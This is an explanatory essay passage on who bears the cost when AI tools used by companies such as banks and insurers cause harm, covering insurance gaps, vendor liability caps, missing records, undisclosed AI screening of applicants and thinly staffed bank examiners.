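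An insurance exclusion affects rich and poor companies differently. A large bank without cover has to pay for its own mistakes, which should make it more careful. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets causes $10 million of harm. It can pay at most $2 million, so the people it harmed lose at least $8 million. It also has less reason than the bank to prevent the harm, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. A law could require such companies to carry insurance, as most drivers must, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

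### Where the chain breaks

Contracts can separate the company that pays for harm from the one that could have prevented it. For example, if a vendor limits its liability to one year's fees of $100,000 and a fault in its hiring software causes $3 million of harm, the vendor bears at most 3.3% of the cost, even if the employer compensates everyone. Yet the vendor may be the only one able to correct the model. Large customers can refuse such terms, but small ones usually have to accept them.

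Such a clause divides the cost between the two companies but doesn't normally remove the applicant's claim against either. PYMNTS reports that the OCC's framework raises the question of whether bank contracts specify who pays when an AI tool causes harm. Vendors may also have to warn the bank before changing how their AI works, and the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests adding rights to audit and to prompt notice of incidents. A vendor may build its product on another firm's model, in which case the bank depends on a company with which it has no agreement.

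Missing records can defeat a claim even when the law is on the claimant's side. In the California case against Cigna, three plaintiffs could not challenge PXDX because the company's files held no PXDX letters for them. Missing records can also hurt the company. Alexander Feick, a vice-president at the cybersecurity company eSentire, said of work done by AI agents in an ITPro article, "If you can't reconstruct the chain, you can't defend the workflow". But a company with a weak review process may be better off without the evidence. Rules like the EU's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence reduce this advantage.

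Sometimes no one at a company is responsible for an AI system because the company doesn't know it has one to record. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* describes how a vendor may add AI to a bank's software in a routine update, so that the bank's list of AI systems is out of date the next day.

People who don't know that software rejected them can't ask for a review, complain or sue. New York's law was supposed to ensure that applicants were told, but they are often unaware that AI has screened them, according to the Comptroller's findings as reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Mobley had to infer it, partly from a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. A company that handles complaints well may receive more of them than one that never tells people software rejected them, so a regulator that relies on complaints can end up investigating the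 wrong companies.

Regulators could make up for this by inspecting companies on their own initiative, but they need people who know what to look for. Staff cuts and retirements have reduced the number of experienced examiners at American banking agencies, according to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*. The agencies' work is growing, too. By June 2026 AI came up in every bank examination, according to a Reuters source quoted in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October the agencies were asking whether banks could track and audit their AI agents' decisions and shut the agents down.

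An examiner with more banks to cover and less time for each faces the same choice as a reviewer with too many claims. She can accept the bank's statement that a person approves every payment, or she can ask for the approval times and re-decide a sample of the cases herself. The second option takes days and requires training.
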